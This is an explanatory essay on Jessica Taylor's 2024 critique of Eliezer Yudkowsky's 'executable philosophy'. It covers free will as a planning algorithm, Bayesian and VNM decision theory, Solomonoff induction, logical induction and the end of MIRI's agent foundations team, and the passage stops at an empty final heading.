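# Jessica Taylor's critique of Eliezer Yudkowsky's "executable philosophy"

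## What is executable philosophy, and how was it meant to work?

Executable philosophy is Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for a way of doing philosophy meant to help design artificial intelligence and make it safe. Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Many readers know him better for the Sequences, his essays on belief, decision-making and the sciences behind them. According to Quaerendo's *Rationality: Abridged*, he wrote them as daily blog posts over about two years between 2006 and 2009. An edited version appeared as a book in 2015.

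Jessica Taylor studied computer science at Stanford and was a research fellow at MIRI. In September 2024 she published *Executable philosophy as a failed totalizing meta-worldview*, an essay arguing that the larger project around Yudkowsky's method had failed. The method is narrower than that project, and it is distinct from both the general outlook of the Sequences and MIRI's later mathematical research.

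### Two meanings of "executable"

The main statement of the method is *Executable philosophy*, a page last edited in June 2016 on Arbital, an online encyclopedia where Yudkowsky set out much of his thinking on AI alignment. He gives "executable" two meanings. First, a philosophical analysis should be "effective" in Alan Turing's sense, so that a programmer could use its terms in writing a program. Second, it should arrive in time, and Yudkowsky wants adequate answers within years or decades. He takes this second meaning from entrepreneurs, who use "execution" for getting a thing done.

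Yudkowsky takes some answers as settled because someone with a few decades to spend cannot reopen every old question. He assumes that the universe is a single causal process, mathematically simple at the lowest level, with nothing non-natural in it, and that human thought is computable. He offers no proof of either premise, but argues that physics has done so well at reducing complicated objects to small uniform parts that its record outweighs any philosophical argument to the contrary. The remaining work is to find the correct reduction. Yudkowsky warns that most naturalistic theories will still be false, even if one of them is true, so being naturalistic is not enough reason to accept a theory.

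Yudkowsky's most ambitious tenet is that most philosophical issues worth pursuing can and should become subquestions of how to design an AI. Instead of "What is goodness made out of?" he asks what algorithm would compute goodness. Every term in the answer must also be computable, so nobody may define "good" in terms of "better" without a way to compute "better". He means this as advice for philosophy in general, but a reader commenting on Arbital's *Executable philosophy* page doubted that it applies so widely. The reader asked how one would put "Are there unverifiable truths?" into AI terms, or the question of when one thing is part of another. The question about parts does look hard to translate, but the one about truths is easier than the reader supposes, since Gödel and Turing proved theorems very close to it, about what no mechanical procedure can prove or decide. The tenet is also difficult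 to test, because its defender can always reply that a question that can't be translated was not worth pursuing.

### Free will, step by step

Yudkowsky's standard worked example is free will. He set it as homework for his readers in *Dissolving the Question* (2008) and called it one of the easier puzzles.

Physics appears to fix what a person will do, yet the person feels able to do otherwise, so philosophers traditionally ask whether free will is compatible with determinism. They collect arguments for each position and defend the strongest. Yudkowsky sets that question aside and first asks which algorithm, running in a human head, feels from the inside like this conflict.

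He thinks the substitution guarantees an answer. "Free will" may not name anything coherent, in which case the compatibility question has no answer. But people do feel the conflict, and if thought is computable, an algorithm in their brains produces that feeling. The guarantee therefore depends on the computability of thought, one of the premises he took as settled. The substitution also guarantees only that an answer exists, and finding it could take decades of neuroscience.

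The second step is to supply the mechanism, and Yudkowsky published his own attempt in *Possibility and Could-ness* (June 2008). He starts from a planner, one of the oldest kinds of AI program. The planner has a starting state, a goal and a set of actions. It works forward from the start, labelling every state it can reach "reachable". If it can get from San Jose to San Francisco, and from San Francisco to Berkeley, it labels Berkeley reachable too. Once it labels the goal reachable, it has a plan. It must label the available actions reachable from the outset, since otherwise it would have nothing to search.

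If human brains run something similar, then on Yudkowsky's account a person experiences the label "reachable" as "I could". A planner has to work out the consequences of several actions before picking one, and it does not know which it will pick until the calculation ends. So even a fully deterministic planner has to treat many actions as open. A person who hears that physics is deterministic takes this to mean "every action except one is impossible", which clashes with the labels. The person has mistaken a label inside the planner for a feature of the world. Once the person distinguishes the label from the world, "I could jump off that cliff, if I wanted to" and "it is physically impossible that I will jump" can both be true, because the person's brain may be built so that it never chooses to jump. A sequel, *The Ultimate Source*, traces the feeling of freedom to not yet knowing one's decision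 and having the options labelled as reachable.

Yudkowsky wants an explanation of the feeling of free will to work like a "stack trace", the record a programmer reads to see which parts of a program called which others just before an error. He rules out one popular kind of answer, such as the claim that hunter-gatherers who believed in free will were more optimistic and so left more descendants. Even if true, this would explain why brains have the feeling but not how they produce it.

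The process stops when the issue no longer feels confusing, which takes more than a persuasive position. Yudkowsky lists some checks on the Arbital page: whether any dissatisfaction lingers, whether the solver has merely cut off the interesting parts of the problem, and whether one could write the code for an AI that would be confused in the same way. He concedes in *Dissolving the Question* that a person can feel finished without being finished. This is a weakness in the stopping rule, since a wrong theory can also bring relief. Writing the code is a stronger check, but it shows only that some algorithm would produce the confusion, not that people use that algorithm. A local group of readers had this problem when they tried the free will homework. *Solution to the free will homework problem* (2019) describes their algorithm, which answers "Could X have happened?" by searching through possible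 histories. The group thought it reasonable but were much less sure that people work that way.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had already reached something close to Yudkowsky's solution. His *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2002) attributes the sensation of free will to a deterministic mechanism that uses a non-deterministic theory as a computing device, at a stage open to introspection. The conclusion itself is much older. "I could have, if I had wanted to" is roughly the formula of classical compatibilism, which goes back to Hobbes and Hume. Yudkowsky adds to that formula an account of how the intuition that determinism rules out free will arises. He does not explain why running a planning algorithm should feel like anything at all, and a critic could fairly call that the harder half of the problem.

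### Chess and the test of code

Free will is an example of how the method takes a confusion apart, and chess helps explain what makes a theory "effective". Suppose a philosopher writes twenty pages analysing a good chess move as one that is better than the alternatives. The paper may be correct, but it wouldn't help a programmer write a program that plays chess.

Another Arbital page, *Unbounded analysis*, describes such a programmer trying to write the program. The programmer's theory refers to the "ideal goodness" of each move, perhaps represented by a Greek letter. The programmer writes the code that displays the board and accepts the opponent's moves, and uses random numbers for goodness, intending to write that module later. When the time comes, the programmer doesn't know what code to write. With practice, a person can notice this gap in a theory while still at the whiteboard by asking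 "Can I write code yet?"

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton, and argued correctly that a man was hiding inside. He also argued that no machine could ever play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, while no chess move follows necessarily from the position on the board. Claude Shannon supplied the missing idea in 1950, which was that a program can search the whole tree of legal continuations. The tree is finite because a game is drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The program scores the final positions as won, lost or drawn and works backwards, counting a position as won for the player to move if at least one legal move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. This defines a better move using only the rules of the game. No physical computer could finish the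 search, but the procedure would work in principle, and later programmers could try to approximate it.

Approximation can lead to what Yudkowsky calls greedy reductionism, which is mistaking the one part of something that somebody knows how to compute for the whole. For example, a chess programmer may find that controlling the centre of the board tends to help, write code that measures it, and conclude that a good move is just one that controls the centre. Yudkowsky applies this warning to his own approach, saying that asking how to design an AI that computes goodness doesn't solve the problem of goodness, though it does put it in a practical setting.

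The history of computer chess supports the demand for computable terms better than it supports the timetable. Shannon's paper came 114 years after Poe's essay, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion 47 years after that. *Unbounded analysis* says the obvious reason Shannon succeeded where Poe had failed is that Turing, Alonzo Church and others had worked out what computation is in the meantime. Even if Poe had fully adopted the programmer's discipline, he would still have lacked that concept.

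### The charge against academic philosophy

Yudkowsky does not think AI designers can simply borrow from philosophers. He first blames philosophers' incentives. Everyone can keep publishing while a dispute stays open, so an unsolvable problem is, in a phrase he quotes, "like a biscuit bag that never runs out of biscuits". His main example is metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about and whether any are true. He says most theories in the field involve non-natural or irreducible properties, and the few naturalists must keep defending the idea of a natural universe when they could be working out what goodness is in one. He also says many philosophers have never learned to notice whether a concept could be turned into a working program.

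Luke Muehlhauser, who later led MIRI, extended the charge to naturalists in *Philosophy: A Diseased Discipline* (2011). He granted that many of them understand that intuitions come from cognitive algorithms, but he still found a lower signal-to-noise ratio in their work than in cognitive neuroscience or AI, partly because they spend so much effort re-reading Hume and proving again that people are made of atoms. He made exceptions for Nick Bostrom and Daniel Dennett. He also noted that the computer scientist Judea Pearl had built his theory of causality on philosophers' earlier accounts of counterfactuals. This is an awkward example for critics of philosophy, since a programmer can run Pearl's theory.

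Survey results count against the claim that naturalists are few. Bourget and Chalmers's *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* shows that 50% accepted or leaned towards naturalism about philosophical method, and 31% towards non-naturalism. That question covers philosophy as a whole, not ethics specifically, but PhilPapers' *Survey questions* also lists naturalist realism, the view that there are moral facts and that they are natural ones, as one of five standard options on morality. The 50 to 31 split does support Yudkowsky's other point, that the profession has not accepted naturalism and moved on.

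Philosophers say similar things about themselves. The Philosophers' Magazine's *David Chalmers argument junkie* quotes Chalmers's thesis that there has been no large collective convergence to the truth on the big questions. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) says that philosophers have divided their big questions into small ones, as scientists do, but are so suspicious of taking one another's findings for granted that the small answers do not add up to large ones. If that is the explanation, the problem is too much intellectual caution rather than careerism, and changing the rewards for publication would not fix it.

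A professional philosopher wrote a generous reply to Muehlhauser under the initials "djc", and other readers guessed that this was David Chalmers. Djc thought it healthy for Yudkowsky's readers to ignore most professional philosophy, because the subject sometimes advances when people work in isolation and draw out the consequences of their assumptions without arguing about them, though they also make mistakes and reinvent existing ideas. On this view, Yudkowsky is entitled to take naturalism as given, while the philosophers who keep examining it do different work that is also needed. Isolation also made Yudkowsky's work harder for specialists to understand. Djc had sent his long paper on decision theory to five of the world's leading decision theorists, and those who answered had not grasped the main idea, which djc blamed on the way the paper was written.

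### The formal core of the Sequences

The method involves looking for algorithms, but it doesn't describe the algorithm of an ideal reasoner. For that, the Sequences draw on three pieces of mathematics, all older than Yudkowsky's essays. Karnofsky's *Bayesian Mindset* describes the everyday version as a habit of thinking about real decisions in terms of probabilities and expected value.

Bayesianism is the view that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability and that new evidence should change them by Bayes' rule:

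P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here H is a hypothesis and E is the evidence. Suppose that 1 person in 100 has a disease, and that a test detects 90% of the sick but gives a false alarm for 9% of the healthy. Of 10,000 people, 100 are sick, and 90 of them test positive. So do 891 of the 9,900 healthy people. Someone who tests positive therefore has a 90 in 981 chance of having the disease, or about 9%.

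The usual defence of these laws is that anyone who breaks them can be sold a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. Someone who gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 60% chance will pay 60 cents for each of two tickets, one paying a dollar if it rains and the other a dollar if it does not. They spend $1.20 and receive $1 either way. A commenter on Taylor's essay adds that the bookmaker must know no more than the bettor, since losing to someone with inside information is not irrational. This condition matters a good deal for reasoning about mathematics.

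VNM utility theory carries the idea from belief to choice. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if someone's preferences among gambles meet four axioms, then that person chooses as if maximizing expected utility, which for a gamble with outcomes x₁, x₂ and so on is

p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

where each p is a probability and u assigns a number to each outcome. The axioms require that the person can compare any two gambles, that the preferences do not run in circles, that no outcome is infinitely better or worse than another, and that mixing the same third gamble into both options does not reverse the choice between them. The numbers come from the person's own choices. Give the worst outcome 0 and the best 1. If someone is indifferent between a quiet weekend and a 70% chance of the best outcome (with the worst otherwise), the weekend has a utility of 0.7, and the person must prefer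 an 80% chance of the best to the weekend. The theorem does not tell anyone what to want.

Bayes' rule needs a starting probability for every hypothesis, and Solomonoff induction provides one. It treats each hypothesis as a computer program that prints predictions, and gives a program of n bits the weight 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. For the sequence 010101, a 10-bit program might repeat "01" forever, while a 20-bit program might print 010101 and then only ones. Both fit the data, but the shorter program has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight. If these were the only candidates, the next digit would be 0 with a probability of about 99.9%. Solomonoff's predictor weights every possible program this way. No computer can carry it out exactly, because no general procedure can determine whether a program will ever print its next digit.

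Marcus Hutter combined this kind of prediction with the maximizing of expected reward in a theoretical agent called AIXI. It was the first complete specification of an agent with unlimited computing power, and *Unbounded analysis* counts it as a watershed for alignment theory. AIXI depends on a wall between the agent and the world that only observations and actions can cross. Nobody had an equally complete specification for an agent without that wall, which could drop an anvil on its own head. Gaps of this kind became MIRI's research problems. None of the three formalisms appears on the Arbital page that defines executable philosophy. A person can look for the algorithm behind free will without using Solomonoff induction, or be a committed Bayesian and still think the whole Arbital page is wrong.

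## What does Taylor say has failed?

Taylor published her essay on 4 September 2024, expanding it from a post on X. She begins with Yudkowsky's goal of creating friendly AI, his older term for a very capable AI whose goals are good for people. He hasn't done so, and Taylor sees little hope that he will. But she thinks this failure is hardly informative, because building a machine that makes things go well forever was never a plausible objective.

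Bayes' rule supports her point. Suppose someone thinks Yudkowsky's philosophy has a 50% chance of being right. They also think he would have had a 2% chance of building friendly AI by now if it were right, and no chance if it were wrong. Failure was then 98% likely if he was right and 100% likely if he was wrong, so learning of it lowers their confidence in the philosophy only from 50% to about 49.5%. Taylor instead looks at the related, more modest goal of completing a general account of how to think and decide.

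### The argument

Taylor doesn't number her premises, but they come to this:

1. Bayesianism, VNM utility theory and Solomonoff induction formalize something close to common-sense rationality, by which people know that the world is round and that they shouldn't play the lottery.
2. In the Sequences, Yudkowsky builds a totalizing meta-worldview on these ideas. Technical people can pick it up fairly easily, and it is effective for something so simple.
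3. This meta-worldview is not closed, because there are open problems about how to formalize and solve real situations.
4. Closing it would be useful whether or not anyone went on to build friendly AI.
5. MIRI tried to close it by recruiting mathematicians and computer scientists.
6. They made some progress but did not come close, and MIRI has since eliminated the team.
7. So the attempt to complete the meta-worldview has failed.

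A meta-worldview is a general account of how to form beliefs and make decisions, which someone can use to argue for particular beliefs about the world. Taylor's examples of such beliefs are that AI alignment is important, that an AI could improve itself explosively fast ("foom"), and that the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true. On that interpretation, every possible outcome of a measurement happens in some branch of reality. Yudkowsky favours it partly because it needs one rule fewer than a theory in which the other outcomes vanish, and Solomonoff induction gives more weight to shorter programs. A physicist could accept that weighting and still think he has applied it wrongly. Taylor often writes "(meta-)worldview", which blurs the distinction her argument needs between the general account and the particular beliefs. Yudkowsky's general account of reasoning could still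 be right even if he turned out to be wrong about foom.

A "totalizing" meta-worldview is supposed to apply to every domain, and a "closed" one has no unsolved problems about how to apply it. A woman deciding whether to accept a job in another city would need a list of gambles, with their outcomes and probabilities, before she could use VNM utility theory. The theory includes no method for getting from a real employer and a real city to such a list. MIRI's researchers wanted a method that would work for any physical situation. A closed meta-worldview would leave her only the calculation to do.

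Taylor thinks closure would have practical value even if no computer could finish that calculation. She says only that people could make real decisions by first formalizing them within a computational framework. Shannon's procedure for chess had a similar value. No computer could carry it out, but programmers could use it to understand what their shortcuts were meant to approximate. In the same way, two engineers arguing about a dam could write down one decision problem and find out whether they disagree about the chance of a flood or about the value of the valley the dam would submerge. Taylor adds that the tractable version of the framework would be friendly AI. Closure is therefore most of the way to Yudkowsky's larger goal, with only the step of making the computation feasible remaining.

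Taylor says closure would "certainly" be of practical value, but she doesn't show that this is certain. A chess programmer who picks a poor shortcut soon finds out, because the program loses games. The engineers wouldn't get that feedback until the dam had stood for decades, and they might keep arguing about approximations as they had argued about the dam.

Taylor's premises about MIRI have the best support. She was one of the recruits, and the recruiting strategy is also on record. In *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, MIRI's side describes the community it is trying to gather as people who do research, more than people who will influence others. Muehlhauser compares the task there to writing autopilot software, where engineers choose a very different architecture from the one they would use to minimise design effort. As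 an example of MIRI's progress, Taylor names one paper, on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted. Her statement that the team "didn't come close" is an insider's judgement, and she does not say how far the team got on each open problem.

Taylor gives no evidence that the meta-worldview is effective, though she puts "correct" and "winning" in quotation marks. Yudkowsky's readers had disputed its effectiveness for years. Scott Alexander, writing as Yvain, argued in 2009 that advanced training in rationality brings few practical benefits beyond ordinary good sense. A commenter on Taylor's essay who recalled that dispute still thought the community had been useful in the pandemic, as one of the few sane voices. If Alexander was right, the meta-worldview was less impressive than Taylor allows, and her claim that it was worth completing is somewhat less persuasive.

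### Three readings of the failure

Taylor considers the possibility that totalizing meta-worldviews fail in general. She attributes roughly this position to David Chapman, a writer who holds that people need informal skills to apply formal systems and that nobody can formalize those skills. She accepts that a failed attempt is some evidence for his view, but suggests that this attempt may have failed for particular reasons. Perhaps MIRI's philosophy was mostly correct but recruiting analytically strong technical people was the wrong way to complete it, or perhaps the philosophy was not mostly correct and somebody needs to start from a different one. She also mentions "non-technical social problems" as a plausible cause but doesn't describe any.

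These readings are compatible, since an institute can have both a bad philosophy and a bad recruiting strategy. They also leave out the possibility that the philosophy and the recruits were both good but the job was too big. One commenter made nearly this point, saying that about ten people working for about ten years cannot reliably produce groundbreaking philosophy, and that MIRI had done far better than one would expect of such a team. Taylor used the same reasoning when she set aside friendly AI. If nobody should have expected the team to finish, its failure to do so is weak evidence about anything else. Taylor never says how likely she thought success was at the start.

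She also doesn't say outright which reading is true. She says she mostly doesn't see people acting on the view that the philosophy was mostly right. Her main exception is Orthogonal, a research organisation working on agent foundations. She counts her own writing as showing "some interest", though she says it tends towards a wider scope of philosophy and away from closure. Her posts fit that description. Three weeks before the essay, she published *A computational complexity argument for many worlds*, on a subject from the Sequences, and in the spring she wrote about the halting problem and first-order theories. The same year, she also wrote long reviews of the Cognitive-Theoretic Model of the Universe, a metaphysical system, and of *Xenosystems*, a collection by the philosopher Nick Land.

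But the number of people acting on a view is weak evidence of whether it is true. Researchers leave sound programmes when the money runs out or when other work looks more urgent. Taylor leaves the same gap in her treatment of the third reading, where she asks whether there is an opportunity to start from a different philosophy but not whether the old one was mistaken.

Taylor ends up closest to Chapman. She accepts that practical rationality now involves his informal skills, but she takes this as a comment on the current state of rationality frameworks "rather than a universal", which leaves open what somebody might formalize later. The title of her essay sounds more final than that. One commenter agreed that MIRI's programme had failed but thought it odd to write off a project of reducing the world to mathematics, which goes back to Democritus or at least to Turing, because one institute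 had not finished it in ten years. The commenter thought the meta-worldview was roughly right but still incomplete. The complaint is fair as applied to the title, but Taylor lists almost the same view among her three readings.

### Why she would not write new Sequences yet

Taylor sees no opportunity at present to write something like the Sequences again, though some of their admirers think somebody should. When Yudkowsky wrote them, she says, Bayesianism and expected utility were already familiar and credible in elite technical circles, and were discussed in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. He could assemble a worldview from ideas his readers already half accepted. Taylor doesn't think enough credible abstractions are now in circulation to do this again.

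She blames this partly on social changes. Fewer people believe in neoliberalism, meritocracy and much of science, she says, and fewer think that apolitical, technical thinking is what people should be doing. Postmodernism, which she describes as a general critique of meta-narratives, has reached more of the technical elite, and the rest spend more effort opposing it. People worried about AI risk have moved from technical research towards politics, and technical research itself has shifted from agent foundations towards experiments on deep learning.

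The textbook is the only evidence she offers for any of this. Her claim about AI risk is the easiest to check, and MIRI's closing of its own team is one example. Her claims about meritocracy and postmodernism would need polling, or at least examples. They would also explain a shortage of willing readers better than a shortage of ideas, since an engineer who loses faith in meritocracy can still use Bayes' rule. A commenter suggested that the physicist David Deutsch has already built the kind of worldview she says is missing, mostly from the universality of computation and Karl Popper's ideas about explanation. Deutsch's two main books came out in 1997 and 2011, so they show that materials other than Yudkowsky's were available in his day, but do little to show that anyone has found new ones since.

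Taylor calls the present stage "post-paradigmatic". The vocabulary comes from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, who described how competing schools give way to a paradigm, a shared framework for deciding which problems are worth working on and what counts as solving them. Taylor thinks one such framework has broken down and no rival is ready. She expects a "pre-paradigmatic" stage to follow as different abstract ideas become credible, and perhaps a new paradigm after that. Kuhn thought that scientists keep a paradigm until they have another to replace it, and that anyone who gives one up sooner has left the science. This fits agent foundations fairly well, since many who stopped believing in the programme went to work on something else.

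She suggests two possible sources of the new ideas. People who experiment with deep learning systems and try to understand them may arrive at credible abstractions about agency, which could fill some of the gaps that informal judgement fills now. Reading old philosophers such as Kant, as Popper did, may also help. Meanwhile, she thinks wider interdisciplinary study is reasonable for the intellectually ambitious, but she doesn't say which disciplines they should study or how they would know it was working. The advice fits her earlier remark that people can also get a totalizing worldview from interdisciplinary academic work, though less easily than from Yudkowsky.

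### Two challenges from readers

Yudkowsky has published no known response to the essay. In the comments, one reader asked Taylor what makes a worldview totalizing, and whether Newtonian mechanics or Euclid's geometry would count. Taylor answered that Newtonian mechanics would not, because it describes the physical laws of matter and is not even a theory of how to do science. It covers one domain and cannot expand into others.

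A totalizing account has to cover questions that Newton's laws don't, even though those laws were supposed to apply to every object in the universe. An astronomer can use them to work out where a planet will be next year, but not to decide whether to trust the observatory's records or whether astronomy is worth the money.

The reader then asked whether someone who used decision theory as much as possible would be pushed into a totalizing worldview, since decision theorists hold that there is exactly one best action for any set of goals and any sequence of observations. (This is slightly too strong, since two actions can tie and the answer also depends on the probabilities one starts with.) Taylor replied that decision theory itself is fairly narrow but people could apply it to practically any decision, and that executable philosophy and the Sequences include further aspects. She did not say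 what those aspects are or answer the question about the person. Her distinction suggests that "totalizing" describes how someone uses a theory more than what the theory contains. If so, a mathematician at MIRI could have worked on decision theory for years without holding a totalizing worldview.

Another reader asked whether MIRI had ever set out to "solve philosophy", and suspected that it had taken up philosophical problems only as a side effect of trying to build friendly AI. The reader quoted the opening of Yudkowsky's Arbital page, where he says the method is for problems that arise in designing or aligning machine intelligence. Taylor quoted his tenet that most philosophical issues worth pursuing can become questions about AI design. She didn't think anyone had used the slogan "solving philosophy", but she still called the project philosophically ambitious. She also asked whether her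 essay had given the impression that MIRI was trying to solve philosophy. It had, partly because she had written that Wei Dai and Michael Vassar earlier doubted that a small technical team could complete "the philosophy".

Taylor's reply about MIRI's aims succeeds. She said that she and other MIRI researchers would regard their problems as philosophical. Her examples were decision theory, logical uncertainty and ontology identification (working out what an AI's goals refer to when its model of the world changes). She asked how anyone could build friendly AI without solving much of philosophy. A person can need answers to philosophical questions without pursuing them for their own sake, so both sides could be right about MIRI's motives.

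The reader had a better objection, which Taylor did not adequately answer. The reader asked in what sense executable philosophy had failed, since it had never had a fair test if MIRI never applied it systematically to philosophical problems. The reader also thought it had done very well on free will. Taylor replied that MIRI had "axed" its agent foundations team and that very few people were continuing the work. That would show that people have largely abandoned a research agenda, but not that asking which algorithm produces a confusion is a bad way to do philosophy. Yudkowsky's 2016 timetable also allowed for decades, so the method was not yet overdue when Taylor wrote. She accepted that some of the problems might be solved in several decades, but said that by then, on many of the researchers' own forecasts, superintelligent AI would already exist.

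## How far did MIRI's research get, and does its end show failure?

Taylor's three examples of unsolved problems are decision theory, logical uncertainty and value loading. All three come from MIRI's agenda for agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an agent that is part of the world it models could reason, decide and hold values. The one result she names is about logical uncertainty, and it leaves most of the other two problems unsolved.

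### The three gaps

In Taylor's list, decision theory covers the step that the woman with the job offer was missing, which is turning a real situation into a list of gambles. Suppose a program must take either a $5 note or a $10 note, and its code makes it take the $10. To compare the options, it has to work out what would happen if it took the $5. But the program is deterministic, so "this program takes the $5" is a false statement about its own code, and in ordinary logic a false statement implies every other statement. "If this program takes the $5, it will receive a million dollars" and "if this program takes the $5, the building will burn down" are therefore both true. A program that relied on such statements would have no sensible way to choose.

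People routinely handle questions like this. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) gives the example of Fermat's last theorem. Asked in 1993 what would follow if the theorem were false, a mathematician would have said that a certain unusual kind of elliptic curve must exist. Nobody would have answered that 1 = 2, although strictly speaking that follows too. MIRI's researchers wanted a formal account of the sensible answer.

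Value loading is the problem of formalizing what people want. VNM utilities come from a person's choices, which can conflict. For example, a smoker might buy a packet every morning and pay for a course on quitting every January. An AI with a utility function fitted to the daily purchases would supply cigarettes, while one fitted to the courses would hide them. The VNM theorem gives no reason to prefer one set of choices to the other.

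Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows. Garrabrant and colleagues use the 87,653rd digit of π as an example. Suppose it is a 7, but nobody has worked it out. By the laws of probability, if A implies B, then B must be at least as likely as A. In ordinary logic, every true statement implies every other, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised this problem by 1950.

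### Why not just use probabilities?

A commenter on Taylor's essay had read some of the logical induction paper and still didn't see the difficulty. The commenter gave probabilities to unproved statements when doing research, and was not aware that this had ever led them astray.

Another commenter answered with the example of a right triangle. Someone measures the two short sides as 20 cm and 21 cm, so the long side must be 29 cm. Without calculating this, they bet that it is more than 30 cm, and a bookmaker who has done the calculation takes their money. One could say that the bettor did nothing irrational because the bookmaker had inside information, or one could blame the bettor because the answer followed from what they already knew. The commenter proposed to stop looking for a line between lacking information and reasoning badly. A reasoner could learn to avoid mathematical mistakes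 the way it learns that the sun rises every morning, by losing a limited amount of money before it learns better.

The reader replied that anyone who kept losing to a bookmaker would eventually stop betting, whatever the subject, and still saw no fundamental difference between the two kinds of uncertainty. By then they agreed about nearly everything. The commenter accepted using numbers for degrees of belief but objected to requiring that they obey all the axioms of probability, since a reasoner with limited computing power can't enforce them. So the reader's habit of using such numbers is reasonable, but it isn't strictly Bayesian, and it needs some other standard for telling good numbers from bad ones.

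### Beliefs as prices

Garrabrant, Taylor and three other MIRI researchers proposed such a standard. They imagine a slow source of proofs, such as mathematicians who add machine-checked theorems to a database. On day n, the database might hold every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. A reasoner posts a price for each sentence of arithmetic. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of $0.70 expresses a belief of 70%. The reasoner must buy and sell at its posted prices when it receives orders from traders, which are programs that take the day's number and the history of prices as input and produce orders.

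If a sentence and its negation each cost $0.40, a trader can buy one share of each for $0.80. Exactly one of them is true, so the pair is worth $1, and the trader gains $0.20 without knowing what the sentence means. If the prices never change and the trader buys the pair every day, it gains $200 in 1,000 days, and its gains grow without limit.

A trader "exploits" the market if its possible losses are limited and its possible gains are not. Garrabrant and colleagues calculate these gains and losses by valuing the trader's shares each day under every assignment of true and false that the published theorems still allow. Their logical induction criterion is that no trader that computes its strategy in polynomial time can exploit the market. Polynomial time means that the running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The criterion forbids only unlimited losses to traders with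 limited computing power, whereas the classical Dutch book argument forbids any guaranteed loss, even to a bookmaker with unlimited computing power.

Garrabrant and colleagues then prove that a computer program can meet the criterion. For any single trader, the program can find prices at which that trader has nothing to gain by buying or selling. It merges a list of traders into one large trader, adding more each day, and sets prices at which the large trader has nothing to gain.

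A sentence such as "my price today is below 50 cents" poses a problem for this scheme. At 40 cents the sentence is true and traders should buy it, while at 60 cents it is false and they should sell. If a trader switches from buying to selling exactly at 50 cents, there is no price at which it stops trading. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require traders to adjust their orders gradually as prices change. A trader that buys at 40 cents and sells at 60 must then do neither at some price in between.

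The criterion implies that the price of every sentence converges, and that the final prices obey the laws of probability, with $1 for every theorem and $0 for every sentence that the axioms refute. Prices can also become accurate long before proofs appear. For example, if a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes an enormous time to run, the price on day n of "on input n it outputs 0, 1 or 2" approaches $1 as n grows, even if the proof won't appear for another million days. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas to start trusting the rest. Where no usable pattern exists, prices approach the frequency with which such sentences are true. If the late digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows.

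The paper lists 17 properties that people have wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty, and the program has 12 of them. One of the other five is that confidence in a general claim should approach certainty as the reasoner sees more of its instances. No computable method can have this property along with two of the more basic ones.

This is a good result for executable philosophy, because it turned a philosophical problem into a program that somebody could write. It gives less support to Yudkowsky's low opinion of academic philosophers, since Ian Hacking in 1967 and Ellery Eells in 1990 had already called for weaker versions of the Dutch book argument. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their approach as quite similar in spirit to Hacking's, though they found his methods unsatisfactory.

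### What a real agent would still need

All these guarantees concern the long run. Suppose the two prices of $0.40 stay wrong for the first million days and are correct ever after. A trader who buys the pair every day makes $200,000, a finite amount, so the market still meets the criterion. No one can calculate in advance how long to wait for good prices, and Garrabrant and colleagues themselves write of "abysmal runtime and uncomputable convergence bounds". The theorem therefore wouldn't help someone with a deadline, such as an engineer who has to decide by Friday whether a bridge is safe.

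The program also has no mechanism for choosing which sentences to work on, so it can't prioritize the ones about the engineer's bridge.

Logical induction doesn't solve the problem of the $5 and $10 notes either. While nobody has proved which note the program takes, the probability assigned to "it takes the $5" can stay above zero, and beliefs about what would follow may well be sensible. But that probability eventually goes to zero, and Garrabrant and colleagues have no guarantee that those beliefs are reasonable. They present logical induction as a counterpart to Solomonoff induction, an ideal that might inspire practical methods. They closed part of one of the gaps Taylor lists, and only for a reasoner with unlimited time.

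### The end of the team

Taylor says that around 2017, the year after *Logical Induction*, she was already calling MIRI's technical research likely to fail, and she connects this with growing secrecy inside the institute. Her essay doesn't explain the connection, but presumably researchers who keep their results to themselves get less criticism and attract fewer collaborators. *Logical Induction* fits that explanation, since its acknowledgements list outsiders such as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, as well as people who came to MIRI's summer programme. But one paper can't show what the later, secret work would have achieved in the open.

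MIRI gave a different reason when it announced in June 2024 that the Agent Foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had set up the team, but as AI advanced, they increasingly doubted that this type of work would produce significant results in the time available. Soares had written *Logical Induction* with four others. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a new focus, or letting it continue as an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella with its own restricted funding. They decided to part ways, praised the team's "stellar work" and said its members would continue as independent researchers.

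Three months later Taylor called the agenda "unambiguously a failed project". That could mean that the team has gone, that its problems remain unsolved, or that this kind of mathematics cannot solve them. MIRI's announcement confirms that the team has gone, and the limits of logical induction show that much of the problem list was still open. Taylor's phrase is therefore fair if the project was for MIRI to complete the meta-worldview.

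The announcement doesn't show that the mathematics cannot work. Soares and Yudkowsky could have expected good results in fifty years and still closed the team if they thought superintelligent AI would arrive in ten. Years of work without a complete theory are some evidence that the problems are very hard, but what researchers have managed since is better evidence about whether the problems are hopeless.

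### Players who predict each other

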